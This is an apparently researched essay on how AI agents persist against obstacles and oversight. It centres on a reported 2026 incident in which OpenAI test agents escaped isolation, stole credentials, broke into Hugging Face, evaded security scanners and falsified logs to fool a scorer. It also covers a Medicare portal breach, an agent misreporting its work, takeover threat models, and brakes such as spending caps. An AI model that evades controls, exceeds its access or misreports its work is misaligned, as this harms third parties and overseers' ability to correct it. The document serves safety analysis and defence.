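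Agents that fail often seem to repeat a failed action, though the best figures come from models that are no longer the newest. *OdysseyArena* (2026) found that in 13 of 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the agent kept repeating an action that the environment had flagged as invalid. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), getting stuck partway accounted for 42 to 49 percent of failures among three web agents, the strongest of which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents resemble James's iron filings, pressing against the card. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that such a loop can run forever without a limit on turns, time or spending, which is why common tools for building agents include limits.

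Some agents don't try hard enough. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, describes a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to check 80 files. Claude Code reported that it had checked them all, but it had opened only 11. Anthropic attributed earlier complaints about laziness partly to an attempt to make the model more concise.

Laziness and persistence in AI agents may have a common source. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that models take the path of least resistance despite their rules, and her article presents the attack on Hugging Face as an extreme version of the same behaviour. On this view, an agent that can't get a file will do whatever most easily makes the task look complete. It might find another copy or say that the work is done, and it can do either without thinking about who might interfere.

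### Does inconsistency make persistence less likely?

The most general case against persistent agents is that they are too erratic to persist. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose two agents each have to pay a £100 bill many times. One always pays £110, so its bias is 10, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 100. The other pays £90 half the time and £110 the other half. Its average payment is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and average squared error are both 100. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

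The researchers measured this on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, though they were about as accurate as the short ones.

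In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As model size increased, the models improved faster at aiming for the target than at staying on course. The researchers conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

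If so, this weakens theories that need an agent to follow a long secret plan, but it is much less of a problem for reactive persistence. The paper measures whether results vary, whereas reactive persistence often means reaching the same result by different means. The sales agent might use a colleague's folder on Monday and a backup on Tuesday but produce the same report both times, which this measure would count as perfectly consistent. Some variation between copies would also help them search more of a company's systems, as with Slammer's different starting numbers.

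Inconsistency should still make long workarounds less likely, since an agent that loses track of its task won't complete an hour-long search. But the models in these experiments included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025, and OpenAI's newer model did complete such a search. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets and goals they think were well specified. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would act if a manager asked for a report and forgot to mention that a refusal should be final.

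### Does it grow with capability?

Agents already commonly retry and look for other routes, even when they run on weak models. Some evidence suggests that more capable models do so more often. In the Cornell study, 5 of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became more common with each step from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and with each step from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These five included searching beyond the task and getting round a website's restrictions. If the six models fell in random order, any one behaviour would show that pattern about once in 72 times, so we would expect about 0.2 of the 13 behaviours to show it. The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, because one run often contained several of these behaviours, each pairing of a model with a program had only 84 runs with errors, and all six models came from OpenAI.

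The researchers also ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort, and it behaved unsafely at all of them. Some kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as seeking administrator rights, generally became more common as effort rose.

AISI's runs also suggest that capability matters, but they show that it isn't the only factor. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Mythos 5 and Sol are both very capable, so the gap between them may reflect how their developers trained them. The gap may also be partly accidental. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the nine runs weren't independent.

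Capability probably matters most when the obstacle is hard to get past. Almost any agent can look in the next folder, and whether it does seems to depend a good deal on the program it runs in. GPT-5 made 14 attempts in Magentic-One but only one in Claw Code. Finding a weakness in a sandbox takes skill that earlier models seem to have lacked. If models keep gaining that skill while their willingness to try stays the same, *p* in the earlier arithmetic will rise for the same number of attempts, because more of them will succeed.

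## What did the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 foresee?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had plenty of that skill, but many of them faced an obstacle it couldn't remove, because OpenAI had unknowingly given them tasks with no solution. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their records, and they prepared for their runs to end and their machines to reset, but they seem to have given very little thought to the people who might stop them.

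The two fullest accounts, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), appeared on 26 August 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' messages and written reasoning.

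### Tasks that nobody could solve

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, though they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

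Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model at OpenAI has ever solved. The test's designers hadn't realised that in some of these, the weakness gives no access to the flag. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with each other came from those 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the discussion.

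About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training had also strengthened a habit that OpenAI didn't want. In one task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, and it received a reward for doing so. It hadn't foreseen any interference, so this is reactive persistence. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing had become more common over the course of a training run.

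### Repairs that lasted a day

The first signs came in May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and over time the notes became a message board. On 13 May, an agent looking for the same file tried a Hugging Face access token (a kind of password) that somebody had already exposed online. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

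On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The first serious correction resulted from an accident. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it stopped working. Nothing in either account suggests that they wanted or expected this. Staff investigating the outage the next day found an administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline, paused a number of evaluations and closed the weaknesses they had found. On 6 July they switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. However, the leaders of the response didn't yet know about the message board or appreciate why it mattered that agents were communicating.

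OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The earliest agents in the investigators' records began at about 21:00 UTC, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were communicating again, through a different feature of Artifactory. Around 23:00, an agent that didn't know about this channel set up another, which became the main one. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

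This resembles Arbital's story of the programmers who forbid heroin and get cocaine, except that these were new agents with no memory of the old message board. They shared a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes learned during training to use improvised channels, and that rewards had reinforced the behaviour. So the clean copy of Artifactory removed the messages but not the habit. Fixing a common cause would have meant dealing with the habit, the impossible tasks or the single store that supposedly isolated agents shared. The repairs of 5 and 6 July changed what agents could do in the store but left all three in place.

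### From a request for help to an attack

Within an hour of the main channel's first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. Another agent later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted their flags and finished.

The agents didn't submit the flags they had calculated, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of everything they had done and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned a perfect score.

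The agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. About 1,200 of them used the main channel between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could contain clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there.

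About 700 agents took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the channel, more than 90 percent took part. This is weak evidence about what an average agent would do, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the ones on the channel were mostly already looking for a way to cheat.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on their scruples. One refused to take part. Another proposed in the channel that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

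By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The break-in was serious but fell far short of a catastrophe as defined here.

### How it ended, and when people understood

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that the investigators had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Agents from two batches that had started at different times stopped together, and the investigators hadn't seen any of them discussing a shared deadline. Wijk and colleagues therefore think that some outside process killed them, though they don't know what it was. It is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't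 connect its agents with the attack for another eight days.

The remaining agents carried on. Hugging Face later published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff ran a freely available model on their own machines. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July,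 it knew that a system of autonomous agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who was running them.

OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm went off about activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Agents had gained control of part of these systems. Some of the agents ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access to Artifactory with keys that earlier agents had left there. While tracing this activity on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the break-in. The companies then compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

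By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw the message board in use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents' speed can explain why so much happened on 11 July, but not why people decided on 27 June to let the run continue, when they had an alarm and a correct account of where the activity came from. As at Knight Capital, correction failed mainly at the stage of understanding.

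### What the agents did as obstacles came up

Much of the behaviour fits reactive persistence well. One agent tried to reach the internet and, after OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, found a way round them through Artifactory. An agent also responded after Hugging Face blocked the addresses that agents were connecting from, by looking for others that might get through.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks, but in the examples they saw, the attempts were "fairly myopic". Agents dealt with a check when it would stop their next move. For example, one agent had an upload rejected because a scanner found a password in it, and then looked for a way to disguise the password. This behavior isn't quite reactive, because the agent was looking about one step ahead, as was the OpenAI model that disguised a credential.

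Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, had a similar impression. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and reports that he thought it was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of them did less than the definition of reactive persistence suggests. One found that its access had expired, considered getting a new token, saw no way to do so and decided to wait. Another received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and also waited. A third told the channel that the credential no longer worked. At least the second seems to have mistaken a deliberate human correction for a technical fault. Other agents, however, went back to attacking Artifactory that day and gained administrator credentials again.

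### A scorer that didn't exist

The agents' dealings with the scorer are much clearer cases of anticipatory prevention. It seems fair to count a scorer as an automated overseer because it can stop an agent from reaching its goal, even though it can't switch the agent off. The scorer had not interfered with anyone and never would have, so the agents prepared for interference only because they predicted it.

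The simplest precaution was to avoid looking at the answer. Agents believed that if the calculated flag appeared anywhere in their records, the scorer would later reject even a flag that seemed legitimate. They called an agent that had seen its flag "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

Some of the agents also tried to falsify their records. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and in at least 96 of about 1,300 records (roughly 7 percent), an agent disguised a command or faked its result. All of the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and they found no case in which an agent managed to rewrite an earlier part of its record. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered records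 unless OpenAI means different logs or different attempts.

This foresight was elaborate but not very good. The agents prepared for a check that OpenAI wasn't running, and they wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They ignored the obvious danger that, if the check had been running, a scorer with access to the full record could have read that reasoning.

Another problem was that the scorer would run only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so an agent that waited for a rejection could not respond to it. Some agents therefore left small programs behind to report on the scorer to the others. Most of these programs failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The group could then adjust to a check that ran after each agent had shut down, but only because individual agents had planned for it.

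These experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. In one case, other agents urged an agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run early for the information this would provide, and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to nothing. This is quite different from the usual picture of an AI that looks ahead to stay switched on.

### Successors and resets

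Agents also prepared for their own runs to end. About ten hours after the main channel opened, a new agent appeared with the same task as the channel's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of its findings so that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer later assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

The founder was planning for a spending limit, and neither account suggests that it expected a person to shut it down. But the effect is much the same for people trying to correct such agents, because stopping the founder would no longer have stopped its project.

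The machines that the agents ran on also reset from time to time, which wiped an agent's recent work and its memory of that work. An agent first reported a reset early on 9 July. Later, agents began to save notes on the channel so that the notes would survive a reset, and another agent built an automatic log of when resets happened. Their forecasts of resets were poor. One agent predicted a wave of resets for that evening from very little data, and it didn't come at the expected time. The agents were then unprepared for the large waves around midnight before 11 July. Some agents wanted a reset because they hoped it would load an easier version of their task or erase evidence that they had seen the flag. One volunteered to try to cause a reset, and the others didn't hear from it again.

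The agents learned from interruptions and then planned for the next ones, much as the volunteers in Braver's memory experiment prepared themselves once confusing items became frequent.

| What agents did | Did they predict interference? | Did they act beforehand? | Which overseer did they model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried other addresses after Hugging Face blocked theirs | No | No | None |
| Disguised a password after a scanner rejected it | Only after the first block | Yes, on the next attempt | An automated check |
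| Avoided looking at the calculated flag | Yes | Yes | An automated scorer |
| Tested ways to falsify their records | Yes | Yes | An automated scorer |
| Passed research to a successor | Yes, the end of their own run | Yes | None |
| Saved notes in case of a reset | Yes, after earlier resets | Yes | None |
| Waited after losing access | No | No | None |

### Did they think about people?

Wijk and colleagues searched all the records for reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, and found it only very rarely and in weak forms. The strongest examples concerned outsiders. One agent submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as a routine diagnostic. Another chose a stolen account for an access request partly because it looked more established and so more likely to win approval. A third thought about keeping a method off the channel, in case its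 spread led somebody to fix the weakness before the agent had finished. That last idea is full anticipatory prevention, but the agent only considered it, and the investigators thought such a fix unlikely in the time available.

The agents considered alerting a human to the attack just as rarely. The investigators found between three and six cases, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

Some of Hugging Face's descriptions suggest more cunning. Its disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", and noze's summary of the later timeline lists "persistence and cleanup" among the actions of 13 July. If agents laid false trails for human defenders or cleaned up to avoid being noticed, the case that they anticipated how people would react would be much stronger. But these labels don't establish why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face wrote of decoys before it knew whose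 agents they were, and hundreds of agents trying things that led nowhere might well look like decoys from outside. The investigators' finding is better evidence about motives because they could read the agents' reasoning.

This conclusion is still weaker than it sounds, because the records were far too long for the investigators to read and they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. They found these AI readers unreliable and inclined to favor the agent they were reading about. For the harmful change with the innocent description, the AI reader failed to make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues also can't rule out that the readers lied to them.

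More worryingly, an early search for deception missed the falsified records, which the investigators found only on a later visit, so it could also have missed attempts to deceive people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own search for severe deception had found nothing notable, but they hadn't finished it.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators didn't examine the training runs in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all of their records were from 7 July onwards. They weren't asked whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where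 they note otherwise. They estimate that their records contain a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main channel during the period covered.

### Would it have happened without foresight?

Most of the attack on Hugging Face probably depended on anticipation. Purely reactive agents, which wouldn't have worried about a scorer until one rejected them, would have submitted the flags once they could calculate them, received full marks and stopped. An AI reader sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive for around 60. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and many agents had several motives, but the overall pattern matches what the agents were telling each other.

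So in this case foresight made the agents more dangerous, even though it was mistaken and had nothing to do with avoiding human control.

The agents had already done a lot through reactive persistence. By early July, they had escaped their isolation, reached the internet, taken over Artifactory and overloaded it until it failed. According to the accounts, this began with missing files and blocked connections. One agent created a lasting Artifactory account in June, which may have been a precaution against losing access. Another attempt, in May, involved an agent trying somebody else's Hugging Face token simply because it needed a file. About 30 of the 100 agents in July mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, which they could want without predicting anything about a scorer. Some agents would therefore probably have misused Hugging Face accounts even without such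 a prediction, but an attack by 700 of them, organised over several days, seems much less likely.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

When the investigation came out, Cotra compared the incident with the typical cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or found an answer file. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long they pursued their own projects and how much effort they put into falsifying records.

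She doesn't claim these agents were close to taking over. She thinks they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but easily could have if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to set up a hidden group inside an AI company, and that people would struggle to remove it. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken monitoring and gradually gain control of how the company builds its AI. She also fears there may be no other warning as clear as this one before it is too late.

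The opposing reading is that the agents were easy to stop. Whatever ended the runs on 12 July removed every leading coordinator at once, and none had arranged to survive it. Hugging Face removed the intruders by revoking credentials and rebuilding machines. OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. These crude methods worked without anyone first having to understand the agents' plans. The conditions were also unusual. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 percent of its level in the tests.

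This is persuasive about the agents that were running, but less so about what they left behind. Six days after the lockout, agents running on a different model could still use the keys in Artifactory. OpenAI also found one more copy of the research model in use on 29 July, after the reported shutdown. Neither account suggests that any agent had hidden the copy. People seem to have missed it, so a shutdown can be incomplete even when no agent resists it.

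"More than halfway" is hard to assess, because there is no agreed scale and the remaining distance might be much harder to cover than the first part. The evidence best supports Cotra on ability, since agents that can falsify a record for a scorer can falsify it for a person who reads the same record. Such reasoning was rare in July, which is some evidence that they wouldn't try, as far as the searches can be trusted. Her route to a takeover also relies on agents hiding from people and disabling the means of removing them, which is anticipatory prevention aimed at humans. Even if she is right about where this leads, the incident doesn't show that agents could get there by reactive persistence alone.

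## Can human correction keep pace with many fast agents?

Nine days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI realised what they had done. Within about three more days, it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. The four stages of human correction can run at very different speeds, and being able to shut down quickly doesn't help much until someone notices that something is wrong.

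### Noticing a single intrusion

An Australian case from the same summer took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

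Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent found a way round the portal's blocks. This looks like reactive persistence, since neither OpenAI nor the government describes the agent preparing for blocks before it met them.

| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) | 0 |
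| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |

The agent doesn't seem to have contributed to this delay by hiding its actions. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or set up ongoing access, and neither organization has said that it left misleading evidence. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past runs, so a record of the agent's actions must have survived. However, the evidence against concealment comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting none, and its review could have missed some.

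The known causes are more ordinary. Government systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. After documenting the breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical problem to raise with other technical staff, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report that draws on the BBC. They emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Kwon agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

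Reviewing old records is slow and expensive, even with AI doing much of the reading. By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to help review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review covers tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

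Monitoring can help developers notice breaches sooner. OpenAI now monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if one uses the internet in a forbidden way. Kwon said these changes allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal.

Even with faster monitoring, somebody still has to recognise what an alarm means. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks after its agents used a German wiki as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the activity as another example of misalignment it had already documented, and said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases.

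### Understanding twice as much work

Programmers already have to judge large amounts of AI-produced work. At many companies, a programmer proposes a change to the code and a colleague reads it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

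The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers. The number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

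These percentages don't show that reviewers did more work even as they fell much further behind. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that got a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

In the earlier backlog formula, work that a team can't handle piles up. This company avoided much of that backlog by letting changes through without human review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took at least 63 hours to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Because fewer changes go through careful review, the company's average wait can look healthy while that review stays slow.

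The evidence on errors weighs against a simple explanation of overload. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the week after an AI-labelled change, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to fix a bug in the same code repository, but also about 5 points more likely to add a feature. This suggests that the author was busy more than that the change was faulty. Reviewers also wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-labelled changes than on similar changes by the same author, and took about 20 percent longer to review them.

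He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers can undo only the errors that somebody finds, so reading code less carefully could make the figures look better. The company may also have applied its AI label to safer changes.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed changes with traces of AI less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors differently. Human review was much rarer for "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, at 40 percent or less depending on the sample. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes people made with AI closed without an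 explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than changes by humans, although they merged faster.

Code review is only a rough guide to how people would diagnose misbehaving agents, since most of the reviewed code was presumably fine. But both jobs require people's attention. AI can help people get through more of this work, as it did when Hugging Face's agents cut an analysis of the attack from days to hours, though the staff then have to trust the AI's account of events they haven't checked themselves.

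### Stopping something before understanding it

People can sometimes stop a program before they understand it. Recognising a worm's traffic is much easier than working out which weakness it uses, so Moore, Shannon and colleagues examined how well automatic blocking could contain a worm in *Internet Quarantine* (2003).

The researchers simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second. They ran each case at least 100 times and, to allow for unlucky outbreaks, used the infection level that 95 percent of runs stayed below. They counted a defence as completely effective if the worm had infected no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

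The study compared address blacklisting, which blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic containing the worm's recognisable code. With every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering could start up to two hours after the first infection.

A short calculation explains the 20 minutes. A random address belongs to a vulnerable machine about once in 11,930 attempts:

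4,294,967,296 / 360,000 ≈ 11,930

At 10 attempts a second, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 1,193 seconds, or just under 20 minutes. If defenders block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy.

Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, limiting the worm to 10 percent of machines required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the 18-minute figure for a limit of 1 percent.) At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering was needed within about 2 minutes. The researchers judged that human administrators couldn't routinely intervene in less than a day.

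The block also had to cover almost the whole internet. On the researchers' realistic map of networks, filters at the 100 largest networks covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. A worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines through the few open paths, however fast the filters acted. The slower worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when three quarters of customer networks had filters with a two-hour reaction time.

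Today's agents are much slower than these worms. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, all the agents together took 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds, according to the company's reconstruction. A single machine with the simulated worm would make more than 100 attempts in that time. People may therefore have hours to stop agents, rather than the minutes they would have with a worm, though a few well-chosen actions can do more than thousands of random ones.

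Agents are harder than worms to filter by content. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm rewrites its code in every copy, defenders may need a separate description of each copy, and content filtering becomes no better than blacklisting. Agents pose a similar problem when each finds a different way past a refusal. Cutting off the model they run on avoids this problem, because defenders don't have to recognise what each agent is doing.

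### Repairing one system at a time

Repair depends on how many people have to act. In the Code Red outbreak, a central team could write one patch, but thousands of owners had to install it. It took sixteen days for most affected machines to be fixed, and thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later. One estimate quoted by Moore and colleagues puts the cost of recovery, including from later versions of the worm, above $2.6 billion.

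The work is similarly divided between OpenAI and the more than 100 organisations it contacted. OpenAI can change its model, but it can't repair a weak Medicare portal in Canberra. That portal was an old system, and the responsible minister asked officials to move its data to a better-protected government platform. Such a move takes planning and staff even when the immediate damage is small.

Automatic repair would help where many machines have the same fault and their owners accept updates without checking each one. But owners have reason to hesitate, because a hurried repair by Knight Capital's engineers increased the firm's losses, and an automatic repair could spread a similar mistake to every machine at once.

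### Brakes that don't wait for anyone

Some brakes need neither a diagnosis nor a person on duty. They count attempts, failures or money and stop activity at a set point.

A retry limit is the simplest safeguard. A program might try to open a file five times and then report that it couldn't. Growing delays allow more attempts but spread them out. If a program waits one second after its first failure and doubles the wait after each later one, it makes only 17 attempts in the first day, compared with 86,400 for a program that tries once a second.

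A circuit breaker in software sits between a program and the service it calls. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker blocks every request for a minute, then lets one through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker waits again. This gives the service time to recover, and the breaker works without identifying the cause of the failures.

Stock markets also use the name "circuit breaker" for halts in trading. US exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The halt gives people time to notice and understand what is happening. But a circuit breaker responds only to what it measures, and Knight's runaway orders didn't push the whole market down that far. A hard limit on Knight's own position would have been more useful.

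Spending caps suit AI agents because each step usually costs money. Suppose the sales agent and its helpers again double in number every hour, and each costs $1 an hour. With a shared cap of $1,000, the whole group stops during the tenth hour, when it has 512 members. If each agent instead gets its own cap of $20, the growth continues for much longer, because every new helper adds $20 to what the group can spend. The company that He and colleagues studied set no caps on its AI tools, and monthly spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The company wanted that usage, but a runaway agent could have gone unnoticed in the increase.

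Slowing agents down helps less than stopping them. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact new ones. If every machine used it, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, but its growth would still be exponential. They also describe a trap that answers a worm's connection and then keeps it waiting. The trap doesn't slow a worm that can handle other connections in the meantime, and it would not have slowed Slammer, which never waited for a reply.

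### When an agent meets the brake

These brakes suit reactive agents because such agents don't prepare for them, just as they don't prepare for an off switch. An agent with foresight could disable a brake in advance, stay just below its limit, or start a copy on an account with no limit.

The agent's next action depends on how the brake works. A brake that only refuses a request leaves the agent running, and the agent may treat the refusal as one more obstacle. In the Cornell experiments, agents that hit a website's request limit, which is a brake of this kind, behaved unsafely in about nine runs out of ten. Many organisations would set up this kind of brake first because websites and databases already have it.

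An agent can also reset the count of failures by changing route. With the growing delays described above, it gets 17 attempts a day on one route. If the delays apply to each route separately and the agent finds 500 routes, it gets 8,500 attempts a day. Counting all the failures in a task would prevent this, but somebody has to design the system to link attempts that belong to the same task.

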